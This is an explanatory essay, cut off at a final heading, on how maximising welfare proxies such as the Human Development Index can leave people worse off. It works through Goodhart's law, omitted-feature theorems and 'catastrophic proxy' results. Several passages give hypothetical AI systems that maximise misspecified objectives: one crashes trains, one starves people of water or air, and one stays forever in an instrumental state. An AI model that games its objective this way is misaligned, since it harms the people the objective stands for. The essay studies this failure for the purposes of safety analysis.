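# Whether maximising measurable proxies for human welfare can yield worlds bad for people

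## What are welfare proxies, and how do they come apart from welfare?

A welfare proxy is a quantity that someone measures, or tries to raise, in place of human welfare, which is how well people's lives go for the people living them. Examples include life expectancy, income per head, school test scores, the gap between rich and poor, and answers to happiness surveys. Governments use such numbers to set budgets, and charities use them to choose projects. Companies that build artificial intelligence use a similar measure, user approval, to shape how their systems behave. Nobody can observe the welfare of a whole population directly, so anyone who wants to improve it on a large scale needs a proxy, and proxies often work. In *Building less-flawed metrics*, a guide to designing measures for institutions, Manheim (2023) credits metrics with improvements in medicine, education and business, then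 discusses their failures.

A proxy can track welfare closely enough for everyday comparisons but stop tracking it once a government or a machine searches hard for whatever raises the proxy most. The proxy could then keep improving while people's lives get worse.

*True value* is how good a state of the world is, all things considered, whether or not anyone can measure it. A *target* is a measure that someone uses to assign rewards or penalties, or that an optimiser uses to make choices. An *optimiser* is any process that searches through options for the one that scores best, and *optimisation pressure* is how hard and how widely it searches. A ministry that compares three clinics and funds the best applies a little pressure, while a system that could consider every possible way of running a country would apply a great deal.

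### What the proxies stand for

Philosophers have three main theories of what welfare is. Hedonism holds that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering, so a hedonist must approve of a machine that feeds people pleasant experiences for life. Desire theories hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want, or what they would want if they knew the facts. Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as health, friendship, knowledge and freedom, are good for a person whether or not they enjoy or want them.

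A proxy can relate to welfare in different ways, depending partly on the theory of welfare. Health is a *part* of welfare on most objective lists. Income is a *cause* of welfare, because money is good for what it buys. A test score is only a *signal*, valuable for the learning it indicates. A hedonist would count health as a cause too, because on that view an illness harms someone only when it shortens or spoils their experience.

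The difference matters once someone tries to raise the proxy. If health is part of welfare, more health is a gain in itself, though people may have given up other things for it. More income helps only while people can use it to improve their lives, so a raise does little for a worker with no free time to spend it. Raising a signal may bring no gain at all, as when a pupil gets a higher test score by seeing the answers beforehand and learns nothing.

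Education also shows that the goal a proxy stands for can itself be unclear. Manheim lists what people want from schooling: life satisfaction, fitness for the job market, curiosity, informed citizens, and perhaps a contribution to scholarship. These aims conflict, and the people who set priorities seldom discuss them. Grade averages and college completion correlate poorly with long-term outcomes, so a school system that raises both may serve some of these aims at the expense of others without anyone having chosen that trade-off.

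### The Human Development Index

The best-known attempt to put a country's welfare into one number is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes. It began as a correction to a cruder proxy. According to UNDP's *Human Development Index (HDI)*, the agency's introduction to the measure, the purpose was to make people and their capabilities the test of a country's development, where economic growth alone had been the test before. The index combines health, education and income. UNDP's *HDR25 Technical Notes* (2025) give the formula, which first turns each dimension into a score that runs from 0 at a chosen minimum to 1 at a chosen maximum:

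Health index = (life expectancy − 20) / (85 − 20)

Education index = the average of (expected years of schooling / 18) and (mean years of schooling / 15)

Income index = (ln income − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100)

HDI = (health index × education index × income index)^(1/3)

Expected years of schooling are the years a child now entering school can expect to receive, and mean years are the average that adults aged 25 and over have received. Income is gross national income per head, in 2021 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. In 2023, Benin had a life expectancy of 60.8 years and an income of $3,806. It scored 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income, which gives an HDI of 0.515.

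The logarithm and the geometric mean in the formula both reflect judgements about welfare. Because of the logarithm, doubling income adds about 0.105 to the income index whether people go from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $30,000 to $60,000. Income above $75,000 adds nothing. UNDP justifies the logarithm by describing each dimension index as "a proxy for capabilities" and reasoning that each extra dollar expands what people can do by less than the one before. The geometric mean, in the last line, multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, so a country cannot make up for a zero in one dimension with high scores in the others, but this protects only the dimensions in the formula.

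Suppose a government cares only about raising its HDI. It confines people to their homes and supervised exercise yards, because traffic, alcohol, infections and dangerous sports kill. It makes schooling compulsory for adults as well as children, because mean years of schooling would otherwise take decades to rise. Life expectancy rises from 75 to 82 years and the education index from 0.70 to 0.80. Assume, generously, that income per head stays at about $14,300, which keeps the income index at 0.75.

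| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 75 years | 82 years |
| Health index | 0.846 | 0.954 |
| Education index | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Income index | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| HDI | 0.763 | 0.830 |

The country's HDI passes 0.800, where UNDP's label changes from "high" to "very high" human development, even though people can no longer leave the house. The formula doesn't measure whether they can. By current standards, the rise would be a spectacular success. The global HDI rose by 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020, according to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026). The regime's one policy has therefore raised the country's HDI by as much as more than thirteen years of progress at the pre-2020 pace.

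The assumption about income matters less than one might expect. With health and education at their new levels, the income index could drop from 0.75 to 0.58 and the HDI would still be no lower than before the government locked everyone up. That drop means income per person falling by about two thirds, from $14,300 to about $4,700, roughly Nepal's level in 2023.

How much the people of this country have lost depends on the theory of welfare. If welfare is an objective list that includes freedom, confinement harms even those who do not mind it. For a desire theorist, the harm is as large as the desire to go out, which is strong in most people. For a hedonist, the harm depends on how confinement feels, so a hedonist could in principle approve if the inmates were cheerful. But the HDI does not measure feelings or desires either, so a hedonist could not tell from it if they were wretched.

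UNDP acknowledges that the HDI "captures only part of what human development entails" and names inequality, poverty, human security and empowerment among the things it leaves out. We can call the HDI a *subset proxy*, meaning a proxy that omits some of the features that matter. To fill the gaps, UNDP publishes companion indices. The inequality-adjusted HDI lowers the score for each dimension according to how unequally people share in it, which takes Nepal from 0.622 to 0.437 in the 2023 figures. But this adjustment would not expose the confinement regime. If everyone receives the same compulsory schooling, the discount for educational inequality shrinks and the adjusted index rises faster than the plain one. Another companion index lowers countries' scores for carbon emissions and material use, and a population that stays indoors would quite possibly do well on that too.

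The example is a warning that leaving freedom out of the index becomes dangerous when the index is someone's whole objective. UNDP does not use it that way. The agency recommends it for raising questions, such as why two countries with the same income per head have different results in health and schooling. That is a sensible question to ask about existing countries, and the omission does limited damage to the answer.

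### Grades of bad outcome, and bad for whom

"Worse" can mean several things, and arguments about proxies often switch between them. Suppose we score worlds by their true value, with today's world at 50 and the best attainable world at 80. An optimiser working from a proxy might bring about a world at 65, which is a *shortfall* because it is worse than the best attainable world, though still better than today's. A world at 40 is a *loss* because it is worse than today's. A *catastrophe* ruins or ends lives on a large scale. Shortfalls are nearly universal, since hardly any measure picks out the very best option, and they are no reason to stop measuring. Evidence that a proxy is imperfect shows that it will probably produce shortfalls, but it takes a further argument to show that it will produce a loss or a catastrophe.

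A related idea is *proxy failure*, in which further increases in the proxy lower true value. This can happen while true value is still well above its starting point. If mild health rules raise the country's true welfare from 50 to 60 and stricter ones then lower it to 55, the second step is a proxy failure, although people remain better off than when the government began. The index rises at both steps, so someone who watches only the index cannot tell them apart.

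The confinement regime could belong to any of the grades, depending on how harsh it is and how much freedom matters compared with seven more years of life. Someone who thinks freedom matters little might call it a gain, though a smaller one than gentler methods could have achieved. Most people would presumably call it a loss, and if the guards shoot those who go outside, it may be a catastrophe. The HDI is 0.83 in all these cases, provided the shootings do not lower life expectancy.

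An outcome is *bad for people* if it makes somebody's life go worse, and *bad in itself* if it makes the world worse, whether or not anybody's life goes worse. The destruction of a forest that no one will ever visit or depend on may be bad in itself, and some philosophers say the same of inequality. Others accept the *person-affecting claim*, that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, so they deny that anything can be bad without being bad for someone. True value covers both kinds of badness if both exist. A world could therefore be bad for the people in it and yet, on some views, contain more of something that is good in itself.

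UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* introduces a Nature Relationship Index covering 152 countries and territories. Countries with low HDIs score almost the same on it as countries with very high ones (0.62 against 0.61), so knowing a country's HDI would barely help to predict its score. Whether the HDI, by omitting people's relationship with nature, leaves out part of human welfare or something valuable apart from welfare depends on why one thinks nature matters.

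### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the 1970s, an economist and a social scientist working on quite different problems each wrote a classic statement of the suspicion that a measure becomes less reliable when it is used as a target.

In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management. Charles Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, the reprint of the original paper, describes the experience of operating it as "troublesome and at times unhappy". Goodhart's Law comes from a conference that the Reserve Bank of Australia hosted in Sydney in July 1975. The bank published the papers the next year, and its *Select Bibliography of Published Research by the Reserve Bank of Australia* identifies Goodhart's as the first to mention "Goodhart's Law". In a later recollection, which a blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), Goodhart explains what prompted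 it. Economists might have expected their predictive relationships to weaken somewhat during the oil shock, high inflation and property crash of 1973 and 1974, but the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the quantities that the authorities had chosen as targets. Goodhart proposed, as a "humorous, throwaway line", that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once the authorities use it for control. Three decades later, Goodhart (2006) was still applying the law, this time to the European Central Bank's strategy on inflation.

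Donald Campbell, a founder of programme evaluation, studied how governments judge their social policies. In 1976 he wrote that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more the indicator will be subject to "corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt" the activity it is meant to track (quoted in the article *Campbell's Law*). One of his examples was a police force judged by the proportion of crimes it solves. Officers fail to record complaints, or delay recording them until they have solved the crime. They also press suspects to confess to crimes they did not commit in exchange for lighter treatment, and then count those crimes as solved.

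Goodhart and Campbell published at almost the same time, though Manheim thinks Campbell seems to have had the idea first. Their claims differ. Goodhart's is that a relationship that used to support predictions stops doing so, which leaves the authorities with a useless measure. Campbell's is much more alarming for human welfare, because it adds that the activity being measured also deteriorates. When an innocent suspect confesses to improve the clear-up rate, the statistic becomes less accurate and the real culprit goes free.

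Most people know the slogan "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" rather than Goodhart's or Campbell's original wording. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, an earlier version of the same guide, credits the slogan to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. The 2023 version instead credits Keith Hoskin, with a blunter wording in which every target becomes a bad measure. Both slogans leave out the originals' qualifications. Goodhart wrote about what regularities *tend* to do, and Campbell about what becomes more likely as reliance on a measure grows. Neither said that a target always ruins its measure or that the damage always exceeds the good. Goodhart's law is more sensibly read as a tendency for measures to stop tracking what they stood for once people use them as targets. How far a measure drifts, and with what consequences, depends on the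 mechanism.

### Four routes to divergence

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the standard account of how proxies diverge from what they stand for. In its model, a regulator wants to achieve a goal G (the true value) but can observe only a metric M (the proxy). The regulator permits only states of the world in which M is above a threshold, and raising the threshold increases the optimisation pressure. The paper distinguishes four ways the link between G and M can fail: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

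**Regressional** divergence occurs because every measurement contains some error, so selecting for high scores favours lucky errors as well as real merit. If a charity tries a hundred village programmes, surveys people's wellbeing after each, and expands the one with the best result, that programme is probably good, but error probably also raised its score.

The size of the effect is easy to work out in the simplest case. Let the score be true value plus noise:

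M = G + N

Assume that G and N are independent, that both follow a normal distribution around zero, and that they have equal variance. Now pick an option that scores 4. Before the measurement, true value and noise had exactly the same distribution, so there is no reason to assign more of the 4 to one than to the other. The expected value of each must be the same, and the two must add up to 4, so each is 2. An option that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. More generally, the expected true value is the score multiplied by

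variance of G / (variance of G + variance of N)

and if the noise had three times the variance of the true value, a score of 4 would point to a true value of only 1.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the effects, because it applies to every inexact metric. It is also the mildest. In this model, a higher score always means a higher expected true value. An option that scores 3 has an expected true value of 1.5, so the charity was still right to prefer the one that scored 4. The result is usually no worse than a shortfall, but noise can do net harm when people accept real costs because of inflated scores. If the winning programme costs the equivalent of 3 units of welfare, it yields a profit of 1 at face value but a loss of 1 in expectation.

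In the **extremal** case, the relationship between proxy and goal holds over the range in which people observed it but fails outside that range. Manheim gives the example of basketball, where height helps but so does coordination. Extremely tall people usually have less coordination than merely tall people, so a team that recruited on height alone would choose players who are too tall.

Life expectancy is a good example of a welfare proxy. Within the range of policies that countries have tried, longer lives generally go with clean water, safe workplaces and decent hospitals, all of which people want anyway. Health rules do restrict freedom, but a seat-belt law restricts it so little that a statistician could leave freedom out of the model and predict welfare nearly as well. House arrest restricts freedom too much for the model to leave it out. Manheim and Garrabrant call this problem model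 insufficiency: people fit a simple model where the omitted factors have little effect, and selecting for the proxy then leads to conditions where those factors have a large effect. They distinguish it from a change in regime, in which different rules apply past some boundary. Their example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for, so the damage at a given reading suddenly jumps.

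Extremal divergence can be far worse than regressional divergence. In the noise model, a high score is always some evidence of high true value. The extremal models don't guarantee this, and they put no limit on how bad the far region can be. The confinement regime achieves its excellent HDI through extremal divergence. This kind of divergence also depends most on optimisation pressure, because a modest search among familiar policies would never reach the region where the relationship between proxy and welfare fails.

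**Causal.** A regulator can also break the link between a proxy and its goal by intervening on the wrong part of the system. Suppose that pupils who understand mathematics score well on a mathematics test. A school can raise scores by teaching mathematics, or by drilling pupils in how to eliminate wrong answers and budget their time. The drilling acts on another cause of the score and doesn't improve understanding. In the crudest case, a teacher changes the marks. This can happen without measurement error or extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that it can happen even when the regulator fully understands the relationships, because intervening changes them. For example, building enough windmills in one valley will alter the wind that made it a good site.

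Optimising a proxy often does little direct harm. Manheim and Garrabrant note that intervening partway along the chain from goal to metric need not affect the goal, and that coaching in test skills does not imply a worse outcome overall. But people lose whatever else the effort could have achieved. A child who spends a year on test technique instead of history and music could lose a lot.

The fourth route is **adversarial**. People who know what the regulator is measuring can raise the measure to serve their own goals. Suppose a health ministry pays clinics according to the share of their patients who recover. A clinic can raise that share by curing more people or by turning away the very sick. If it turns them away, the ministry pays it more, and the patients who most needed a doctor do not have one.

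Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases where agents exploit a metric that the regulator chose for its own purposes from cases where the regulator creates the motive by offering a reward. In an example of the second kind, British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some people bred the snakes to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant signal that the story may well be a legend, but the mechanism is sound, and it leaves people worse off than before the reward, with more cobras. An opponent can also seek out the cases where the metric and the goal diverge, so flaws that would rarely matter under honest use matter all the time.

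Real cases tend to mix these routes. The confinement regime begins as an extremal failure, but if school inspectors' jobs depend on attendance, they will soon start marking absent pupils as present, and the index will include schooling that never took place. Manheim and Garrabrant say that how much this matters depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy, so they regard the problem as especially serious for artificial intelligence.

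## When does maximising an incomplete measure make things worse?

The confinement regime raised its HDI by sacrificing freedom, which the index leaves out, but one invented country cannot show how general the problem is. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built a mathematical model to find out when maximising an incomplete measure must leave people worse off. They had AI systems in mind, but the model fits a ministry or a university department equally well. The philosopher Neth applies it to such institutions in *Against Proxy Optimization* and argues that the original case for harm needs repair.

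### Why omitted features end at their minimum

The model describes a state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each feature that matters. The features might be health, freedom and friendship. Neth points out that they might also be the wellbeing of different people, so a measure can leave out people as well as goods. A national happiness survey that never reaches prisoners is incomplete in this way. True value rises with each feature, and every feature has a lower bound.

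The model represents limited resources with a cost function that rises whenever any feature increases. Only states whose cost is within the budget are possible. The budget could be money, time, land or anything else that forces people to give up some of one thing to get more of another. The proxy rises with each feature it counts and does not change with the others. An optimiser then moves the world through a series of possible states, by any route, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

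Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles on a final state, every feature the proxy omits is at its lower bound there. For example, if the proxy counts health and omits freedom, freedom is at its lower bound in that state.

1. Imagine that the optimiser has reached the highest affordable health score, and that people still have more than the minimum of freedom.
2. Take away a little freedom. The new state costs less, because every feature costs something, and the health score is the same as before.
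3. Spend the saving on a little more health. The state is still affordable, and the health score is now higher.
4. So the score in step 1 was not the highest affordable one after all. At the true maximum, people can have no freedom above the minimum.

The same argument applies to any other omitted feature, because it relies only on freedom using resources without adding to the score. It does not depend on how much freedom is worth or on the optimiser being hostile to it.

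Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this result with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the wellbeing of the community. True value is the sum of the four scores, and the squares of the scores can add up to no more than 100. The best site scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. If the designers measure and maximise only revenue and engagement, and no score can fall below 0, the site ends up with about 7.07 on each of those and 0 on diversity and wellbeing. The total is about 14.1, and it would be the same whichever two features they measured.

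But it is not always bad for an omitted feature to end up at its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the outcome "may not even be suboptimal". Suppose a hospital's measure of success omits marble floors, which patients like a little. The best hospital on a given budget may well have no marble. The theorem establishes where the optimiser ends up, but showing that people are worse off there takes a further argument.

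### Health and freedom in numbers

Neth gives an example small enough to work by hand. It has two features, which we can call health, x, and freedom, y (Neth calls them happiness and beauty). True value is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and the budget is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each extra unit of a feature uses twice as much of the budget as the one before, so going from 0 to 1 uses 1 unit of the budget and going from 3 to 4 uses 8. The best state therefore splits the budget evenly, with 10 units for each feature. Then x = y = log₂ 10, or about 3.32, and true value is about 6.64.

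Maximising health alone reduces freedom to 0, which still uses 2^0 = 1 of the 20 units available and leaves 19 for health. Health is then log₂ 19, about 4.25, and since people have no freedom, true value is also 4.25. This is a loss for a world that started at (3, 3), worth 6, and a small gain for one that started at (2, 2), worth 4, though still well short of the possible 6.64.

The table shows one possible route from (3, 3). That state uses only 16 of the 20 units, so the optimiser can put the remaining 4 into health before it has to cut freedom.

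| | Health | Freedom | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Spare budget spent | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| Freedom cut to 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Freedom cut to 1 | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| Freedom cut to 0 | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

Health improves at every step, while true value rises, returns to its starting level and then keeps falling. Giving up the first unit of freedom adds 0.42 units of health, and giving up the last adds 0.08. In a world that starts at (2, 2), the same method can raise true value from 4 to 6 and then lower it to 4.25. Proxy failure occurs along the way, even though true value ends higher than it began.

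Neth defines two quantities to measure this. *Ideal proxy loss* is the true value of the best feasible state minus that of the state that maximises the proxy. Here it is 6.64 − 4.25, about 2.40, wherever the world starts. Discovering and maximising true value is worthwhile if doing so uses up less than 2.40, in the same units. *Actual proxy loss* is the true value of the starting state minus that of the state that maximises the proxy. It is 1.75 from (3, 3), where maximising the proxy makes things worse, and −0.25 from (2, 2), where it makes things better. Actual proxy loss is the relevant quantity when the only alternative is to do nothing.

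### The compactness condition

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for a general condition under which maximising an incomplete proxy drives true value arbitrarily low. Their condition is that, for any chosen level of true value, such as −100, the set of all states that fit the budget and are worth at least that much must be *compact*, ignoring the lower bounds for now. Here, compact means that the set includes its own edges and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. If you keep changing the world in one direction, you therefore eventually reach states that either exceed the budget or are worth less than the chosen level.

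The health and freedom example meets the condition. The budget keeps each feature at or below log₂ 20, about 4.32. If the two must add up to at least −100, neither can be lower than about −104.32, so the collection is bounded.

Given compactness, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that maximising any incomplete proxy brings true value to or below a chosen level, provided that some omitted feature has a low enough lower bound. Suppose freedom could fall to −10, which might stand for torture and forced labour. Freedom at that level requires almost no resources, so health rises to 4.32 and true value falls to about −5.7. If freedom could fall to −100, health would still be 4.32, but true value would be about −95.7. In both cases, health is only 0.07 units higher than when freedom stops at zero.

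Where compactness fails, an incomplete proxy can be harmless. In another of Neth's examples, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, true value is x + 2y, and the proxy is y alone. A unit of y uses as much of the budget as a unit of x and is always worth twice as much, so the best policy is to put everything into y, which also maximises the proxy. Human goods seldom keep a constant value like this. A tenth coat, for example, adds little for someone who already has nine.

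Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a set of conditions, including diminishing returns of this kind, is sufficient for compactness. As the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, summarises them, the gain from each feature must shrink towards zero as the feature grows, each extra unit of a feature must use at least some fixed amount of resources, and neither the resources a feature needs nor its value may depend on how much there is of the others. The last condition is doubtful for human welfare, because healthy people learn more easily and educated people look after their health better.

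Neth objects that the theorem shows only that people would end up worse off if the lower bounds were low enough, which they may not be. Starting from (2, 2), compactness holds, but maximising health is still an improvement because freedom cannot go below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do state that the bounds must be low enough, but their summary, that optimising an incomplete proxy indefinitely leads to "arbitrarily low overall utility", is easy to read as if it had no such condition. For any real measure, the result depends on how bad life is when an omitted feature reaches its minimum. Losing all freedom, which is slavery, is far worse than living in a drab town with no public art.

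His other objection is that compactness rules out any account of true value that limits how bad things can get. If no state can be worth less than −50, then the set of affordable states worth at least −50 includes every affordable state. That set is not compact, because features can go down for ever without breaking the budget. Yet such a limit is quite plausible, since a finite number of people who can each suffer only so much might well have a worst possible state. Neth rescales the true values in the example to between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped function that preserves their order. Compactness now fails, but (3.32, 3.32) is still the best state, and someone who maximises health still takes the world from (3, 3) to the worse state (4.25, 0).

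This second objection shows that compactness is the wrong test for whether a proxy does harm. It does not refute the theorem, since true value cannot fall without limit if it is bounded below.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two replacement conditions that directly concern the omitted features. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one.

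If Minimal Balance holds, maximising the proxy falls short of the best states, because it puts all the omitted features at their minimum and none of the best states has them all at their minimum. If Actual Balance holds, maximising the proxy makes things worse than they were at the start, because it puts the crucial feature at its minimum and every state like that is worse than the starting state. In the health and freedom example, Minimal Balance holds from any starting point. Actual Balance holds only if the starting state is worth more than 4.25, so it holds at (3, 3) and fails at (2, 2). Maximising health alone can therefore benefit a society that is already sick and unfree but harm one with a decent amount of both.

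Neither condition implies a catastrophe unless the omitted feature is something people's lives depend on. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result to a model of economic growth in which an AI system maximises consumption under a definition that omits a necessity such as fresh water or breathable air. By the same reasoning as in the marble floors example, the system provides none of that necessity, and everyone dies.

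To support Minimal Balance, Neth compares it to a fair bargain. If the features were parties dividing up the budget, the proxy would represent only some of them, and a fair division would presumably give something to at least one of the others. The comparison is most convincing when the omitted features are people. To support Actual Balance, Neth appeals to the idea that the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded and that things are as they are for some reason.

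Actual Balance is a strong assumption, though, because it requires that no achievable amount of health, education and income could make up for reducing the omitted feature to its minimum. Someone who would rather live an ordinary life today than a long, prosperous one under house arrest accepts this for freedom, but a hedonist might not. Once we know that the omitted features end at their minimum, Actual Balance nearly restates the conclusion that maximising the proxy does harm. It is still useful because it identifies the judgement that people who disagree about a particular measure need to focus on.

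The balance conditions also require less from a theory of welfare than Compactness does. Compactness needs a numerical scale for comparing the sizes of gains and losses. Actual Balance needs only judgements about which states are better than others, and Minimal Balance needs only a view about which states are best. People who doubt that welfare can be measured numerically can therefore still use the balance conditions.

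### Harm with nothing left out

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show that adding the missing features to an incomplete measure may not be enough. They imagine researchers who test a proxy for its similarity to true value and then give it to an optimiser of unlimited power. They ask whether a proxy can pass the test and still lead the optimiser to the worst state in that world. They call such a proxy "catastrophic", although in a mild enough world the worst state might not ruin anyone's life.

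Their simplest result concerns a world with a finite number of states, each with a value from 0 to 1. A proxy passes the test if it gives exactly the right value to all but a small share of the states. If no state has a value of 1, a single error is enough to make maximising the proxy lead to the worst state. The proxy can be right about every other state but score the worst one as the best. Their example is a railway junction where two trains approach and an AI system controls two switches.

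| Setting of the switches | Human value | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is correct for three of the four settings, but an optimiser that uses it crashes the trains. With twenty switches there would be 1,048,576 settings, and a proxy that was wrong about only one of them could have the same result. The proxy needs more errors to have this result if people regard some states as perfect. It must then also undervalue every perfect state, or the optimiser might choose one, so it needs at least one more error than there are perfect states.

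Most of the world varies continuously, and for this case Cross and colleagues prove a stronger result. However small the tolerance for error, and however small the permitted probability that a randomly sampled state exceeds it, some proxy meets both limits and still leads to the worst state when maximised. They construct it by adding a spike to the true value function at its lowest point. The spike reaches the top score but is so thin that random sampling almost never hits it. (The full proof also adds a matching dip elsewhere and trims the extremes, so that the proxy still runs from 0 to 1.) If each test has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the spike, a thousand tests have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it. An optimiser, however, searches for the highest score, which is at the top of the spike, instead of sampling at random.

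A limit on the proxy's error in every state would prevent this. If a proxy is never wrong by more than 0.05, the state it ranks highest is within 0.1 of the best, since it can overrate the chosen state by at most 0.05 and underrate the best one by at most 0.05. In *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of their work, Cross and colleagues agree that such a guarantee would rule out the most severe failures, but think nobody could feasibly provide one. An error above the limit in even a small set of possible states would break it.

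Their last result concerns *tradeoff proxies*, which count every feature that matters but weigh them against each other wrongly. In some states, nobody can raise one feature without lowering another. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the set of possible states is bounded, each of these states scores higher than all other possible states on some proxy that rises with every feature. This holds for even the one people would like least. In their example, an AI system runs a restaurant with an objective that includes both meals served and customer satisfaction. If the objective weighs the two wrongly, the system can end up serving as many meals as possible to thoroughly dissatisfied customers.

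The earlier example of health and freedom shows how wrong the balance has to be. Suppose the proxy is w times health plus freedom, where w should be 1. As long as some freedom remains, the optimiser spends w times as much on health as on freedom, so freedom gets 20/(w + 1) of the budget's 20 units.

| Weight on health, w | Health | Freedom | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
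| 2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 9 | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 19 or more | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

A government that gives health nineteen times its proper weight ends up in the same state as one that ignores freedom. But doubling the weight lowers welfare by only 0.17, and people become worse off than they were at (3, 3) only when the weight is more than four times what it should be. In this example, including a feature with roughly the right weight removes most of the danger, which the existence theorem alone would not suggest. Maximising a tradeoff proxy also cannot lead to a state if another feasible state has more of everything. It can lead to the worst state only if the range of possible states has a shape that Cross and colleagues describe as "not terribly natural".

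Their theorems show that these proxies exist, but do not establish how often a real process of training or policy design would produce one. They call the spiked proxy unnatural, and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to serve people well. Calculating the odds would require knowing how probable each proxy is beforehand. Assuming that simpler proxies are more probable would not settle this, because how simple a function is depends on the language used to write it down. Cross and colleagues note that the choice of language can make the probability of a given function as large or as small as one likes.

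Whether maximising a proxy does harm can also depend on how its errors are distributed. If very large errors almost never occur, the distribution has a light tail, like that of human height, where nobody is ten metres tall. If they are rare but do occur, it has a heavy tail, like that of wealth, which includes billionaires. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, and that heavy tails make the strong form more likely. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the gap is independent of the goal. They find that this changes little when both have light tails, and they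 construct a case in which over-optimisation is harmful when the gap has a heavy tail. In the charity example, a higher score was always better news because the noise was normally distributed and so had a light tail.

### When the measured good needs the omitted one

The proof that omitted features fall to their minimum assumes that taking away freedom always leaves more resources for health, which is often false in practice. If people who cannot leave the house fall ill because they get no exercise and see no friends, then cutting freedom may lower the health score, and someone who maximises health has a reason to stop cutting it.

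We can add this to the example by supposing that health can never exceed freedom by more than 2. The highest possible health score is then x = 4, with y = 2, where the cost is 16 + 4 = 20. Maximising health leaves freedom at 2 because cutting it further would lower health too. True value at this point is 6, so a world that started at (3, 3) neither gains nor loses, and one that started at (2, 2) gains 2.

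However, freedom survives only as far as health depends on it. The optimiser keeps 2 units of freedom, well below the 3.32 of the best state. Which freedoms people keep depends on what is good for their health, so they might keep the right to go for a walk but lose the right to vote. A weak connection between freedom and health does not protect freedom. If freedom makes people slightly healthier but uses more resources than it saves, cutting it frees resources and the original proof still applies.

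The protection also disappears if someone finds another way to produce the measured good. *The Economics of p(doom)* considers a version of its growth model in which people are safe until someone invents a technology that provides the consumption the AI system counts without the necessity it omits. The confinement regime's supervised exercise yards are a modest invention of this sort, since they provide exercise without the freedom to go out.

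Economists have studied the same question in the design of pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a teacher who teaches basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which no test measures. They assume that teachers do some of the latter without being paid extra for it. When the test has no random error, the best bonus for each unit of basic skills is

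bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of a little more teaching of basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more teaching of thinking. C₂₂ is how quickly teaching thinking gets harder as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much harder it gets as the teacher does more basic skills. Suppose B₁ and B₂ are both 1. If the two activities compete for the teacher's energy, so that C₁₂ / C₂₂ is 0.5, the best bonus is 0.5. If each makes the other easier and the ratio is −0.5, the best bonus is 1.5, because paying for basic skills also leads the teacher to teach more thinking. If they compete one for one, the ratio is 1 and the best bonus is zero. The best bonus for the same test can therefore be large in one school and zero in another.

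Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that the formula depends directly on whether doing one activity makes the other easier, not on whether their results are more valuable together. Health and freedom may be worth more in combination, since a free person can do more with good health. This gives no protection, because someone who maximises health alone ignores the value of the combination, and it makes the damage worse. If true value in the example were x × y instead of x + y, maximising health would take the world at (3, 3) from 9 to 0, and even the world at (2, 2) would fall from 4 to 0.

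Measuring a good that supports another good creates a further risk. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can stay in a state which is useful only as a route to its goal, or go on to the goal. Reaching the goal brings a large reward, M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy credits the useful state with as little as one twentieth of M, the agent gets a higher average reward by staying there forever. A national measure that treats income as an end could have the same fault, leading people to keep earning more without ever using it.

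### What long-run results imply for moderate optimisation

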